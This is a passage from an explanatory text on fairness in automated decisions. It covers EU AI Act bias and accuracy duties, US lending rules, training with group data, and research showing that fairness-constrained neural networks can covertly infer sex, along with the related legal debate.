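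The EU's AI Act deals with unequal accuracy more directly than American law does. It treats systems for credit scoring, hiring and college admission, among others, as high-risk. Providers of these systems must use data that adequately represent the people the system will be used on, and must check for biases that could lead to discrimination. Their technical documentation must give the system's accuracy for specific groups as well as overall. A bank whose rule was 97% accurate for one group and 48% for another would therefore have to record both figures. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no maximum gap between groups.

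Measuring an accuracy gap between groups requires knowing who belongs to which group. EU data protection law generally prohibits the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems if other data, including synthetic data, aren't sufficient. The provider must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other organisations and delete them once it has corrected the bias. In the United States, Regulation B prohibits lenders from asking about race for most consumer loans other than mortgages, so a lender often can't calculate its own accuracy gap directly.

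These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It is also unclear how far the duties will cover simple formulas such as a lender's scorecard, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression from the definition of AI.

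### Training with group data, deciding without it

A developer can take a middle course between ignoring groups entirely and building a separate rule for each by using group data only during training, as Group DRO does. The finished rule doesn't use group membership, so everyone gets the same formula and nobody has to state their race to get a decision.

Developers often assume that leaving group membership out of a model's inputs avoids disparate treatment. Zachary Lipton and colleagues argued in 2018 that this may only hide the disparate treatment, because a model can reconstruct the group from other features. They illustrated this with simulated hiring data in which hair length stands in for sex.

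A linear rule trained to select men and women at the same rate can harm some of the women it was supposed to help. Suppose an employer hires everyone with at least 5 years of experience, which selects more men than women, and then trains a new rule to equalize the rates. The new rule gives 1 point per year of experience and 2 points for long hair, and it requires 6 points. A woman with short hair and 5 years of experience would no longer get the job, while a man with long hair and 4 years of experience now would. The new rule helps women on average, but it does so through a feature that has nothing to do with the work.

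In 2022, Lohaus and colleagues tested whether training a neural network to give two groups positive answers at similar rates makes the group easier to recover from the network's last layer. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and trained networks to predict one attribute, such as whether a person is smiling, while meeting this requirement for groups such as men and women. They then trained a linear classifier to recover the group from the numbers in the last layer. They tried 72 pairs of attributes, each with 12 strengths of the requirement. In 71 pairs, a stronger requirement tended to make the group easier to recover, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. In one example, the classifier identified a person's sex with 98% accuracy.

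They also built a model that uses group membership openly. Its score is

f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂,

where f predicts the outcome, g guesses the group, and a₁ and a₂ are constants. This is the formula for group cutoffs, with a guess in place of the recorded group. Both f and g are linear in the last layer's features, so their sum is too, and it has the same form as an ordinary shared rule. Nobody could tell from the form of the formula that it contains a guess about sex.

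This open model closely reproduced the decisions of the networks trained with the fairness requirement. Lohaus and colleagues then replaced each person's value of g with a typical value for the other sex. When the task was to predict whether a person is labelled attractive, this changed up to 30% of decisions, while retraining the network from a different random start changed about 7%. They argue that networks trained with the fairness requirement treat people differently by inferred sex or race, and are likely to be unlawful in many situations in the US.

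Lohaus and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds only for some methods on some data. When they predicted smiling, so few decisions changed that they couldn't tell whether disparate treatment was occurring. Their networks also had to equalise selection rates rather than accuracy. On the website, training for the worst-served group makes the rule ignore names, so it relies less on a feature that works differently in the two groups. But for the thin town and the heavy town, the normal range works only because a person's weight is a good clue to where they live. Whether training with group data produces hidden separate rules therefore depends on the features and the aim.

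In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court objected to throwing out the results of an exam that people had already taken, but said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Choosing a formula before anyone applies looks more like designing a test than discarding its results. The philosopher and legal scholar Deborah Hellman goes further and argues that the law allows some uses of race within an algorithm, such as using it to decide which other features to rely on.

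The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view, treating even a race-neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, training a rule to equalise selection rates would be illegal even if the rule cannot infer anyone's race. The opinion does not discuss training a rule to make fewer mistakes about the group it serves worst. A developer with that aim could reasonably argue that the purpose is to judge people correctly, not to change how many of them get the job.
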